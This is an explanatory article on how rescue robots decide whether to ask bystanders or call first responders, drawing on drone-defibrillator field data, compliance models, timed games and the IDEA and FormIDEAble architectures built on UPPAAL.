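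Better evidence on helping strangers comes from cardiac arrests, which are real emergencies involving ordinary people. Someone whose heart has stopped needs CPR, which includes chest compressions, and sometimes an electric shock from a defibrillator. An automated external defibrillator (AED) gives spoken instructions so that an untrained person can use it. In western Sweden, drones fly AEDs to suspected cardiac arrests and lower them on a winch. The emergency dispatcher can then ask a bystander to fetch the device, with an ambulance on its way as the fallback.

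In the first results, from a four-month pilot described in Karolinska Institutet's *Drones delivered defibrillators to patients with suspected cardiac arrests*, the drone arrived before the ambulance seven times, but nobody attached the defibrillator. *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival* (Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues, 2023) covers flights from April 2021 to May 2022. The drone reached 18 patients who turned out to be in cardiac arrest before the ambulance did, and bystanders attached the defibrillator to six of them. In all six cases, more than one bystander was present.

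The fullest data are in *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators* (Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues, 2026). The team listened to emergency calls from 2020 to 2023, a period that includes the flights in their earlier study, and found 62 cases in which the drone came first and a bystander gave CPR. In June 2022, the dispatch centre introduced training and support, including a 20-minute online course, written instructions at every desk and a colleague who could see a photo of where the AED had landed.

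| | Before the training | After the training | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher asked the caller to fetch the AED | 7 of 22 (32%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 30 of 62 (48%) |
| Somebody attached the AED before the ambulance came | 6 of 22 (27%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 26 of 62 (42%) |

The 42% is not the probability that people comply with a request, because in more than half the cases the dispatcher never asked. Some people who were asked didn't fetch the AED, while others, typically volunteers alerted to the scene, fetched it without a dispatcher's request. If all 26 attachments had followed a request, 26 of the 30 requests, or 87%, would have succeeded. Schierbeck and colleagues report that people used the AED in a majority of the cases with a request, so the rate was between half and 87%.

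Even that range probably overstates how often the average bystander would comply. In all 62 cases, somebody was already giving CPR. The other 61 early deliveries fell outside this group, partly because some bystanders were reluctant. The dispatchers also chose whom to ask. In the 32 cases without a request, 16% of callers were unwilling and 16% were distraught. A robot that asks whoever is nearest would probably be refused more often. The requests also came from a trained human on the phone, so the data don't show how people respond when a machine asks.

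The improvement after June 2022 is also hard to attribute to the training, because dispatchers gained experience over the same period and the project received media coverage. Still, much of the loss came before any bystander could refuse, and a robot that always asks would avoid that part of the loss.

Several bystanders were present in 77% of the cases where the dispatcher asked someone to fetch the AED, but in only 41% of the cases where the dispatcher didn't. A lone bystander has to stop chest compressions to fetch the AED, and the instructions let dispatchers decide whether to ask in that situation. IET's *Drone delivers defibrillator directly to remote cardiac arrest emergency in Sweden* describes a July 2026 rescue in which one bystander gave CPR while another collected the AED. A rescue robot likewise needs to account for what its request would make the person stop doing.

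Willingness also depends on the task. *Bystanders’ attitudes towards drone delivered Automated External Defibrillators for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that in England in 2024, patients received CPR in 76.8% of the cardiac arrests that bystanders witnessed, but bystanders used an AED in only 11.9%. Part of this gap is because people don't know where the nearest AED is or can't get to it, but people also fear doing harm and often stay beside the patient even when a device is close. According to *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response*, untrained bystanders in earlier simulations worried more about using the AED than about dealing with the drone. If the same holds for rescue robots, clear instructions for the task may raise compliance more than a friendlier machine.

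There is little field evidence overall. In *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of drone-delivered AEDs up to March 2026 and found 18 eligible ones, only four of them from real emergencies. Collecting a device from the garden is also much safer than carrying someone through a burning building, so these studies may not show how people would respond to more dangerous requests.

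### Putting compliance into a formal model

In the simplest model, every survivor has the same fixed *p*. This makes the calculations easy, but the Swedish cases suggest that it is an important mistake, because a person alone with a patient is in a different position from one of five onlookers.

A designer can instead use a different fixed probability for each kind of person. In IMPACT, an evacuation simulation that Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues extend for their own tests, the chance that one person helps another depends on the age, gender and cultural cluster (a group of culturally similar countries) of both. For example, an adult man helps an elderly woman from his own cluster 40% of the time. These probabilities were guided by research on group behaviour, including the finding that children are more likely to receive help, but users can change the exact values. Relying on age, gender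 and culture also raises questions of fairness.

Another option is to estimate the probability on the spot from what the robot can observe. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues call these observations identity markers. They include saying "we" rather than "I", and how close together people are. Let *s* be the estimated probability that a survivor has adopted the shared identity. If survivors who have adopted it comply with probability *h*₁ and the others with probability *h*₀, then

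*p* = *s*·*h*₁ + (1 − *s*)·*h*₀

IDEA, the robot architecture proposed by Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues, uses a game-theory model to decide whom to ask. In that model, survivors with the shared identity always help and the rest never do, so *h*₁ is 1, *h*₀ is 0 and *p* equals *s*. In their example *s* is 0.75, so the survivor complies with probability 0.75. If *h*₁ were 0.8 and *h*₀ were 0.3, *p* would be 0.675. They acknowledge the simplification and note that other factors, such as mental state, also affect how people behave. Measuring *h*₁ and *h*₀ would be difficult because it requires observing people whose identity is known in some other way.

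Compliance can also be divided by cause. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015) model the people a software system calls on for help by whether they have the opportunity to do the task, are willing to do it and are capable of doing it. In a rescue, the probabilities of these might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold, so *p* is their product, about 0.50. Separating the causes is useful because they need different responses. Persuasion may help with an unwilling survivor, but someone who isn't strong enough needs a second helper or a stretcher.

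A fixed probability also ignores the fact that people get tired while they work. Stochastic hybrid automata can represent this. They work like the six-state rescue model, with two additions. "Hybrid" means that quantities such as fatigue or distance change continuously while the model is in a state, and "stochastic" means that some of the moves are random. Suppose a survivor who has agreed to help may give up at any moment, at a constant rate of 0.05 per minute. The probability *r* of finishing a job that takes *T* minutes is then

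*r* = e^(−0.05*T*)

A survivor who agrees to help has a 0.82 probability of finishing a four-minute job and a 0.61 probability of finishing a ten-minute one. If 80% of survivors agree, the probability *p* that a survivor both agrees and finishes is 0.66 for the shorter job and 0.49 for the longer one. A more detailed automaton could make the rate at which people give up rise with fatigue.

Lestingi and co-authors use such automata in *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios via formal verification*, with examples from healthcare. Their models include several patterns of human error, and the designer sets the probability of each. Statistical model checking then estimates how often the robot's mission succeeds. A designer can try different error rates and see which mission plans succeed most often.

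When nobody knows how likely a person is to do something, the designer can use an under-specified human model, which leaves the probabilities of some of the person's moves unspecified. The model checker then calculates the lowest and highest chance of success over every way the person could make those moves. Suppose 80% of survivors agree to help but the model leaves open whether they finish. Then *p* can be anything from 0 to 0.8, so the checker can't confirm whether a first responder will stay free with the required probability of at least 0.7. If every human move is left open, the result is the worst-case game against an adversary. Leaving more moves open reduces the number of unsupported assumptions in the proof, but also weakens what it guarantees.

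*Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues, 2026) takes a very different approach, using a large language model to simulate evacuees. Each character has a written profile that includes age, job, trust in alarms and propensity to help others, and the model generates each character's actions as a fire spreads. This can produce behaviour that nobody wrote into the rules, such as waiting for a neighbour. In one validation test, two characters walked home past a fire, and the cautious one kept further away than the incautious one. That result is sensible, but the test didn't measure whether either would help a stranger.

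### Can software predict who will help?

Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues built two identity estimators, which are programs that calculate *s* from markers. They assessed both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *fᵢ* is the forecast probability in case *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the program predicts a 0.8 chance that a survivor will help, that case contributes 0.04 if the survivor helps and 0.64 if the survivor refuses. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

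The speech-based estimator scored 0.12. To build it, the researchers collected expressions from videos of survivors' accounts, labelled them, and trained the language model BERT to recognise the ones that suggest a shared identity. The second estimator, for use inside the simulation, scored 0.25, which the researchers considered suitable for evaluation. It is a small neural network that takes the age, gender and cultural cluster of the survivor and the victim as input. The researchers trained it on simulated encounters, recording whether the survivor helped in each one.

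At first sight, 0.25 looks like failure. A program that ignores its input and always answers 0.5 also scores exactly 0.25, because every forecast is off by 0.5. But a low score may be impossible when people are hard to predict. If every survivor really has a 40% chance of helping, a perfect forecaster says 0.4 each time and scores, on average,

0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

The best possible score is then barely better than that of the constant 0.5. The opposite can also happen, and a program that sorts people correctly can get a poor score because it is overconfident. Suppose half of the survivors help with probability 0.3 and the other half with probability 0.7:

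| Forecasts for the two groups | Average Brier score | Does it show whom to ask? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.21 | Yes |

The first two programs have the same score, but only the second helps a robot choose between survivors. Using the second program's 0.9 as a compliance probability in a proof would still be unsafe, because the true value is 0.7.

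Apart from rounding, the simulation estimator's score of 0.25 is no better than the score from giving everyone the average rate. If a proportion *b* of survivors help in the test data, a program that always answers *b* scores *b*(1 − *b*), which is never more than 0.25. Either the markers carry little information, even in a simulation where they determine the chance of helping, or the estimator uses them badly. The researchers could find out which by comparing its forecasts with the simulation's actual probabilities, which they have.

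They also report using 77% of the data for training and 33% for assessing the estimator, which adds up to 110%. Either one figure is a misprint or the two sets overlap, and an overlap would make the score too favourable.

The 0.12 should likewise be compared with the score of a constant forecast, which depends on how many of the labelled expressions suggest a shared identity. If half do, always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and the speech estimator is a clear improvement. If 86% do, always answering 0.86 scores 0.12, the same as the estimator.

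The two scores don't show that speech predicts helping better than age, gender and culture do, because the estimators predict different things. The speech estimator predicts the label a researcher would give to a sentence, and people describing a disaster afterwards may not talk as they did during it. The simulation estimator predicts whether a simulated survivor helps, but it was trained on runs without a robot, so it learned to predict spontaneous help rather than compliance with a request.

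## Can a deadline be guaranteed if people may refuse?

A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on how often survivors comply with a rescue robot, which nobody has measured. To prove that a deadline will be met even in the worst case, researchers use a timed game, which adds clocks to the game against an opponent who controls the survivors.

### The robot against an opponent

The robot makes the controllable moves. The opponent, usually called the environment, determines whether a survivor agrees, whether the survivor later gives up, and when a helper arrives.

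The clocks limit what the opponent can do. If the model includes a rule that survivors answer within one minute, the opponent can delay an answer for 59 seconds but not for an hour. A winning strategy for the robot reaches the goal in every run the opponent can bring about. Dahlsen-Jensen, Fievet and colleagues (2025), in *Controller Synthesis for Parametric Timed Games*, resolve ties in the opponent's favor, because a robot that tries to act at the same instant as a person can't count on acting first.

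As Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *SOS*, a guarantee of this kind depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. It must therefore treat a survivor who breaks one promise in a thousand the same as one who breaks them all. Lestingi and colleagues also describe human decisions as adversarial, but their model assigns probabilities to those decisions.

Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, credit Asarin, Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis with the first proofs that a computer can always decide whether the robot has a winning strategy. These four also showed that the robot needs to know only the current state and the clock readings, not how it got there. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the size of the model. Another UPPAAL tool, UPPAAL Tiga, solves such games in practice.

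### Working backwards from the goal

A solver can find a winning strategy by starting at the end. It begins with the states in which the robot has already won and repeatedly adds states from which the robot can force its way into that set. Dahlsen-Jensen, Fievet and colleagues (2024), in *On-The-Fly Algorithm for Reachability in Parametric Timed Games (Extended Version)*, describe the step with three operations on a set of states *S*:

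- WinningMoves(*S*) contains the states in which the robot has a move into *S*.
- Uncontrollable(*S*) contains the states in which the opponent has a move out of *S*.
- SafePred(*X*, *Y*) contains the states from which the robot can reach *X* just by waiting, without passing through *Y* on the way.

The winning states are then the smallest set *S* that contains the goal and satisfies

SafePred(*S* ∪ WinningMoves(*S*), Uncontrollable(*S*)) ⊆ *S*

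The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and ⊆ means the set on the left lies inside the one on the right. In words, a state is winning if the robot can wait there safely until it either has won or can make a winning move. Clocks take infinitely many values, so the solver works with ranges, such as "Refused, at any time up to minute 2", instead of single moments.

This version has a serious problem in a rescue, where every move into the state Helped belongs to the opponent. Under the definition in the 2024 paper, the robot can't assume that the opponent will ever move, even when a time limit in the model is about to expire. A first responder might therefore never arrive, so no strategy would win. The 2025 paper fixes this with forced moves. If a time limit is about to expire and only the opponent can move, the opponent must do so. UPPAAL Tiga already worked this way, and the 2025 paper supplies the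 theory. The fix also shows how much the proof depends on a rule such as "a first responder arrives within eight minutes", which obliges the opponent to deliver the help.

### The ten-minute example

This example of the method uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. At minute 0, the robot detects a victim who can't move. A helper must reach the victim by minute 10. A survivor answers the robot within 1 minute and, if willing, arrives within 3 more. A free first responder arrives within 8 minutes of a call. Suppose for now that a first responder is always free, that the robot recognises a refusal at once, and that survivors always keep their promises. The robot asks one survivor at a time and waits for the answer.

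Working backwards, a call leads to a win only if the robot makes it by minute 2, because 2 + 8 = 10. Minute 2 is the last safe moment for the fallback. The state Refused is therefore winning up to minute 2 and losing afterwards. The same reasoning gives a latest time for each question:

| Robot's move | Latest safe time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call a first responder | Minute 2 | Help may take until minute 10 |
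| Ask the last survivor before calling | Minute 1 | A refusal may take until minute 2 |
| Ask another survivor before that one | Minute 0 | A refusal may take until minute 1 |
| Ask a third survivor before both | Minute −1 | The robot has not yet found the victim |

The robot can therefore ask two survivors before it calls. If both take a full minute to refuse, the robot calls at minute 2 and help arrives by minute 10. A third slow refusal would delay the call to minute 3 and the arrival to minute 11. If the second survivor agrees, help arrives by minute 5.

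The robot can be sure of having time to ask two survivors, and it can sometimes ask more because its strategy depends on the time elapsed rather than the number of refusals. If the first two survivors refuse within 20 seconds each, at most 40 seconds have passed and the robot can safely ask a third.

*Reachability-time games on timed automata* (2009) studies a related game in which the robot tries to minimize the arrival time and the opponent tries to maximize it. In the ten-minute example, a robot playing that game would call a first responder immediately, because this guarantees help by minute 8 and asking anybody else first makes the worst case later. The robot can ask survivors first only because the ten-minute deadline leaves two minutes to spare.

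### When a survivor promises and then leaves

Now suppose a survivor may agree and then walk away. The robot asks at minute 0. The survivor agrees at minute 1 and should arrive by minute 4. If the robot discovers only at minute 4 that nobody is coming, a call brings help by minute 12, two minutes late.

Better sensors don't solve this, because the opponent can wait until just after minute 2 to make a survivor turn back. Even if the robot notices instantly, it is too late to call. The robot must therefore call by minute 2 even after a promise, unless a helper has already arrived.

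This also exposes a gap in the six-state model, which doesn't let the robot call while a survivor is on the way. Without that move, Promised is a losing state as soon as the robot enters it. Asked is also a losing state, because the opponent can always make a false promise. The robot could then win only by calling without asking anyone.

The worst-case arrival times for four strategies show how much depends on whether survivors keep their promises:

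| Strategy | Promises always kept | Survivors may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Call at once | Minute 8 | Minute 8 |
| Ask one survivor and call only if that fails | Minute 9 | Minute 12 |
| Ask two survivors in turn and call only if both fail | Minute 10 | Minute 16 |
| Ask one survivor and call at minute 2 unless help has arrived | Minute 10 | Minute 10 |

The last strategy meets the deadline in both columns, but the guarantee depends entirely on the fallback, so the proof would be the same if the robot had asked nobody. Asking is still worthwhile because a survivor who keeps the promise arrives by minute 4. The robot could then cancel the call to the first responder, who may already have been travelling for two minutes.

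If no first responder is sure to be free, no worst-case guarantee exists. The opponent can then respond to a call by leaving the dispatcher with nobody to send. Calling no longer ensures a win, so working backwards from Helped adds no earlier state. Having many survivors doesn't help, since the opponent can make all of them refuse.

A team can restore the guarantee only by assuming more. For example, it could assume that at least one of the seven nearest survivors will come when asked, and that the others will refuse within a minute. The seventh answer then comes by minute 7, and a willing survivor arrives by minute 10. If the others may make false promises, each can waste four minutes, so the team has to assume that one of the first two survivors will come. Both assumptions are much easier to discuss than a statement that the robot is safe, though no evidence supports either.

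### Which time limits make the game winnable?

The numbers in the example will change from building to building. A parametric timed game replaces some of them with symbols, called parameters, and asks which values allow the robot to win. Let *A* be the longest time a survivor takes to answer, *W* the longest time a willing survivor then takes to arrive, *R* the longest time a first responder takes, and *D* the deadline. If promises are always kept, a robot that asks *n* survivors before calling needs

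*nA* + *R* ≤ *D* and *nA* + *W* ≤ *D*

If survivors may leave, a robot that waits to see whether one survivor arrives before it calls needs

*A* + *W* + *R* ≤ *D*

With the original numbers, the left side is 1 + 3 + 8 = 12, so the robot has no time to wait. It could wait if a first responder could arrive within six minutes, or if the robot asked only survivors who could reach the victim within one minute of agreeing. The second option needs no extra resources but rules out most of the crowd.

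The 2024 paper derives a condition of the same form for a coffee machine. The user may ask for sugar until time *p*₁, adding it takes *p*₂, pouring the coffee takes *p*₃, and the machine must serve the coffee by *p*₄. It can't serve while adding sugar. The solver finds that the coffee is always on time if *p*₁ + *p*₂ ≤ *p*₄ and *p*₃ < *p*₄. If users can ask until time 5 and adding sugar takes 2, the machine can miss a deadline of 6, because a user who asks at time 5 keeps it busy until time 7.

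No algorithm can solve every parametric timed game. For the coffee machine, the solver kept producing increasingly general answers until the researchers put limits on *p*₁ and *p*₂. Every answer it reports before finishing is correct, so a team that runs out of time can still use the answers it has.

The 2025 paper also produces the strategy itself and a controller that carries it out. No controller can follow the instruction "after minute 1, call as soon as possible", because there is always an earlier moment that is still after minute 1. Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues show that UPPAAL Tiga can produce strategies with this fault. Their own strategies give an interval instead, such as "call at some point after minute 1 and before minute 2".

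They tested the method on a model of a factory cell in which a two-armed robot moves plates from a conveyor belt to a press and then to a second belt. The parameter was the minimum time between plates. Solving the game and constructing the strategy took 2.46 seconds with three plates and 149 seconds with four. Building the controller for four plates took another 2.89 seconds. They then checked the result independently by combining the controller with the model and giving every move to the opponent, which took 3.33 seconds.

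Plates on a belt are simpler than people in a corridor, and the jump between three and four is a bad sign for crowded scenes. In the ten-minute example, a calculation of 149 seconds would take longer than the two minutes the robot has before it must call. Parametric analysis suits this problem fairly well because a team can work out the conditions in advance, and the robot then only has to insert the numbers.

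### Actions that take effect late

The decision to call a first responder has to account for the situation several minutes later, when the responder could arrive. Larsen and Zimmermann study games in which each of the controller's actions takes effect after a delay, while the opponent keeps moving.

In one example, a box on a conveyor belt passes a drill and a painting station before it reaches a piston. The box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each position. The controller must kick it while it is at the piston, and can schedule the kick either 13 or 22 seconds ahead. The box reaches the piston at most 20 seconds after it arrives at the drill and leaves the piston at least 24 seconds after, so a kick scheduled on arrival at the drill, 22 seconds ahead, always works. If the box can spend as little as 6 seconds at each position, it may leave the piston as early as 18 seconds after arriving at the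 drill or reach it as late as 20 seconds after, and no strategy works.

Uncertainty about when help will arrive is less harmful in a rescue, because early help is welcome. Only the longest possible delay matters for the deadline, so a first responder who takes between one and eight minutes gives the same guarantee as one who always takes eight.

Late perception causes the same trouble as late action, and Larsen and Zimmermann cite work arguing that the two are equivalent. In the ten-minute example, asking two survivors leaves no time to spare. If the robot needs five seconds to recognise each refusal, the call goes out at 2:10 and help may arrive ten seconds late. The designer would have to count silence as a refusal after 55 seconds or let the robot ask only one slow survivor.

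Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve all such games if an unlimited number of delayed actions may be pending at once. With a fixed limit, they convert the game into an ordinary timed game by adding a clock for each pending action. Existing tools can then solve it, though the running time may be doubly exponential. A minimum gap between actions provides such a limit. If every call took exactly eight minutes and the robot had to leave at least two minutes between calls, their formula would give a limit of ⌈8/2⌉ + 1 = 5 pending calls, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

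### Is it too pessimistic to treat people as opponents?

Survivors rarely want a stranger to die, and researchers who work on these games also object to assuming a fully hostile opponent. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) calls a fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction of reality", because the environment usually has goals of its own. *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015) says that requiring a win against every opponent is too strict for most applications.

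Pessimism can also do harm in a rescue. The robot calls a first responder at minute 2 whenever a survivor is still on the way, even if nearly all survivors would have kept their promise. Each unnecessary call may delay help for somebody else, and a game with only one victim leaves out that harm.

*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) makes the opponent more reasonable by assuming that each player has a goal and avoids dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Suppose a survivor wants the victim to get help by minute 10. Agreeing to help and going straight there achieves this whatever the robot does. Refusing, or promising to help and then leaving, achieves it only if somebody else comes. Both are therefore dominated, and the robot may assume that the survivor will do neither.

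Even if the survivor avoids dominated strategies, the robot still needs the fallback when a first responder is certain to be free. The robot must avoid dominated strategies too, and relying on the survivor alone is dominated by asking the survivor and then calling the first responder at minute 2. The assumption about the survivor matters when no first responder is certain to be free. The robot then has no strategy that wins in the worst case, but under this assumption it can ask the survivor and be sure of help by minute 4. This guarantee depends on the designer being right about the survivor's goal. A minority of survivors put their own safety first, and promising to help and then leaving achieves that goal, so the assumption doesn't rule it out.

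Other researchers still model the person as an opponent but add assumptions about what the person will not do. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) uses UPPAAL Tiga with a learned model of the human, and its guarantee holds if the person behaves as the model predicts. *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions* (2019) describes a workplace robot that must keep a person's backlog of work above 0% and no higher than 87%, so that the person is neither idle nor overloaded. A solver found a suitable strategy in under five seconds.

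*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) warns that a system can satisfy "if the assumption holds, then the requirement holds" by making the assumption false. A rescue robot could satisfy "if survivors who promise to come arrive within three minutes, the deadline holds" by blocking the corridor so that nobody arrives in time. The paper recommends that a system help its environment meet the assumptions where possible. Here, the robot would clear the way and give directions.

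When a solver finds no winning strategy, it also gives the robot no reason to do anything. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) argues that a system that can't succeed in the worst case should keep working towards outcomes that are possible with the environment's help. A robot without a guaranteed first responder should still ask survivors and call for help, even though nobody can prove that either will work.

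The best argument for the worst-case game is that it shows which assumptions the proof depends on. In the ten-minute example, the proof assumes that the call gets through, that a first responder is free, and that the journey takes at most eight minutes, but not that the survivors are willing to help. The people responsible for an evacuation can make it more likely that a first responder is free, for instance by keeping a crew in reserve, but they have little control over what a frightened stranger does.

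The objection is therefore much stronger against using the game to decide whom to ask than against using it to find the last safe moment to call. "Call at once" and "ask a survivor, then call at minute 2" both win, so the game gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires estimating how likely the survivor is to come and how bad an unnecessary call would be.

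## How does a robot choose whom to ask and still meet its safety rules?

IDEA, which Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues published in 2024, uses game theory to choose between asking a survivor and calling a first responder. IDEA can't guarantee that its choices will meet a deadline or follow a priority rule, so Lestingi and colleagues, including all five of IDEA's authors, followed it with FormIDEAble in June 2026.

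### A game with a hidden identity

IDEA's game has two players, the robot and a survivor standing near a victim who can't move. The robot chooses first. If it calls a first responder, the survivor can wait with the victim or leave on their own. If it asks the survivor for help, the survivor can follow the robot to safety, either carrying the victim or leaving the victim behind.

The robot can't see whether the survivor has adopted the shared identity that common danger tends to create. It has only the estimated probability *s* that the survivor has. Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information.

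The survivor's payoff starts from the chance of getting out, which is 1.0 with the robot or a first responder and 0.8 alone. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues add 0.3 if the survivor acts in line with their identity and subtract 0.3 if not. Acting in line with it means staying with the victim if the survivor has the shared identity, and leaving otherwise.

| Robot's move | Survivor's reply | Payoff with the shared identity | Payoff without it |
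|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the survivor | Carry the victim | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Ask the survivor | Leave the victim | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Call a first responder | Wait with the victim | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Call a first responder | Leave alone | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Whatever the robot does, a survivor with the shared identity does best by staying with the victim, and a survivor without it does best by leaving. If the bonus were below 0.1, a survivor without the shared identity would do better to wait for the first responder than to leave alone. Nobody has measured the values, which Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues chose based on existing research and their own understanding of emergencies.

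The robot's payoff is the expected number of people who get out. It is 3 when a survivor carries the victim to safety, because the first responders are then free to rescue somebody else. Since the robot can predict the reply of each kind of survivor, it only has to average over the two. If asking is worth *a* when the survivor helps and *b* when the survivor refuses, its expected payoff is

*s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*

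The robot works out the same average for calling and picks the larger.

In their simulation, Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues use different payoffs, because preliminary tests went badly when the robot ignored its surroundings. Calling a first responder is worth 1 if one is free and closer than the nearby survivors, 0 if one is free but farther away, and −1 if none is free. If asking a survivor is worth 1 when the survivor helps and −1 otherwise, its expected payoff is 2*s* − 1, where *s* is the probability that the survivor helps. When a first responder is free but farther away, the robot should therefore ask if *s* is above 0.5. In one of their examples, *s* is 0.2 and the first responder is five times as far away as the survivor. Asking would be worth −0.6 and calling 0, so the robot should call, which matches their solver's output.

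The solver, Gambit, looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching alone. It accepts an equilibrium only if it has no randomised moves and the survivor's reply is still the best one after the robot has acted. If it finds none, the robot calls a first responder.

### Why an equilibrium doesn't enforce a deadline

Neither the definition of an equilibrium nor IDEA's game includes time. Distance affects the payoff only by determining who is closer, so a first responder slightly farther away than the survivor gives the same payoff as one at the far end of the building.

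The game also covers only one encounter at a time. Suppose several survivors are nearby, each with an *s* of 0.75, and a first responder is free but farther away. With the payoffs above, asking is worth 0.5 and calling is worth 0, so the robot asks. If the survivor refuses, the robot sets up a new game with the next one, gets the same payoffs and asks again. In the ten-minute example, three slow refusals would delay the call to minute 3, a minute too late. The payoffs are the same at minute 3 as at minute 0, so the robot has no reason to call earlier.

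A deadline that must be met with a stated probability has to be a separate constraint on the strategies the robot may choose. If the designer only adds a penalty for late help, the robot still maximises an average, and a strategy with a good average can be late far more often than the people responsible would accept.

Equilibrium reasoning also assumes that the survivor picks the reply with the highest payoff. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues cite evidence that people do this in professional sports and internet auctions. Athletes and bidders have practice and time to think, unlike most people in a burning building.

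### Adding time, chance and cost to the model

FormIDEAble replaces the game with a priced timed Markov decision process, or PTMDP. *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost*, by David, Jensen and colleagues, defines this as a timed game in which chance, instead of an opponent, makes the moves that the controller doesn't. "Priced" means that each run accumulates costs, such as one unit for each call to a first responder.

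The six-state rescue model becomes a PTMDP when each move the robot doesn't control is given a probability, each state is given limits on how long it can last, and states and moves can have costs. Lestingi and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that uses energy when it moves, recovers energy when it rests, and doesn't follow its controller's decision 20% of the time.

They build rescue models from four reusable patterns:

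| Pattern | What it represents | In the ten-minute example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller decision | The robot picks one of several actions | Ask a survivor or call a first responder |
| Time overhead | An action takes between a minimum and a maximum time | A willing survivor takes up to 3 minutes to arrive |
| Unobservable human decision | A person's choice that the robot can't see, with estimated probabilities | Whether the survivor has adopted the shared identity |
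| Observable human decision | A person's choice that the robot can see and react to | Whether the survivor agrees or refuses |

The robot then needs a strategy *σ* that solves

minimise E*σ*[cost] subject to P*σ*(◊*G* ∧ cost ≤ *B*) ≥ *θ*

E*σ*[cost] is the average cost under the strategy, and the rest of the formula requires the strategy to reach *G* within *B* with probability at least *θ*. "Cost" can mean a different quantity in each half of the formula. For example, a team might minimise the average number of calls to first responders, subject to at least a 90% chance that help arrives within ten minutes. Unlike a penalty, the constraint rules out a strategy with an 89% chance, no matter how few calls it makes.

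### From a decision point to an action

FormIDEAble runs in a loop that starts when the robot's software detects a decision point. It collects the safety requirements and information about the scene, including distances and available resources. It also gets an estimate of how likely the survivor is to comply from an identity predictor. Other software has to handle perception and movement.

A component called the Formal Game Builder fills in the patterns with these values and combines them into a PTMDP. The Formal Game Solver uses the program UPPAAL Stratego to compute a strategy. Another component then finds the state in the model that most closely matches the real scene, looks up what the strategy prescribes for that state and elapsed time, and passes the most probable action to the robot. If the scene changes, the loop can start again with a new model. A separate monitor checks the identity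 predictor against new data and retrains the predictor if its accuracy falls.

Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that people must still choose and combine the patterns by hand, and turn requirements such as "children first" into formal goals. A team would have to do this before the emergency.

The strategy also has to fit in the robot's memory. Stratego's strategy for keeping a car at a safe distance from the one in front was a list of almost six million entries. Ashok and colleagues turned it into a decision tree with 2,713 nodes that kept the same safety guarantee. The tree would also be much easier for a rescue team to inspect.

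### How UPPAAL Stratego finds a strategy

Stratego combines three techniques. David, Jensen and colleagues, in *Uppaal Stratego*, describe how it can first solve a timed game, then learn a cheaper strategy within the solution, and finally estimate how well that strategy performs. In the syntax from UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries*, the three queries for a rescue could look like this:

```
strategy Safe = control: A<> helped && t <= 10
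strategy SafeCheap = minE(calls) [<=10] : <> t >= 10 under Safe
Pr[<=10](<> helped) under SafeCheap
```

The query for Safe ignores all probabilities and costs and specifies only that the strategy must win the timed game by getting help to the victim by minute 10. Leaving out costs makes the problem solvable. According to the 2014 paper on PTMDPs, no algorithm can solve every timed game in which the controller must keep a cost within a bound against an opponent.

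The result can be a permissive strategy, which lists every safe action in each state instead of choosing one. If a first responder is always free and survivors keep their promises, Safe lets the robot call at any time up to minute 2, or ask survivors first as long as it can still call by then.

A permissive strategy is not always useful. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* warns that a strategy for a rule of the form "this never happens" does not have to make progress and may loop forever. For example, a robot that stands still never breaks the rule "don't call before a survivor has had a chance to help". The query above avoids this problem because it requires help to arrive.

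The query for SafeCheap restores the probabilities and costs and looks for the strategy with the fewest calls on average, choosing only among the actions that Safe permits. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) describes Q-learning, one of the available methods. The program simulates many runs to estimate the future cost of each action in each state, then shifts the strategy towards the lower-cost actions. It repeats both steps until it meets a stopping rule. SafeCheap keeps the worst-case guarantee because it uses only safe actions. It is not guaranteed to make the fewest calls on average, because a learner that stops after finitely many runs may have missed a better strategy.

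The last query estimates from random runs how often help arrives on time.

One of UPPAAL's online examples describes a traveller who wants to arrive within 60 minutes. Cycling always takes 42 to 45 minutes. Driving takes about 20 minutes, but there is a 1 in 11 chance of heavy traffic, in which case the trip may take up to 140 minutes. The train can be fairly quick, but it has a 1 in 11 chance of being cancelled.

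| Strategy | Average trip | Arrival within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 28 minutes | Probability about 0.97 |
| Fastest on average | 15.4 minutes | Probability about 0.94 |
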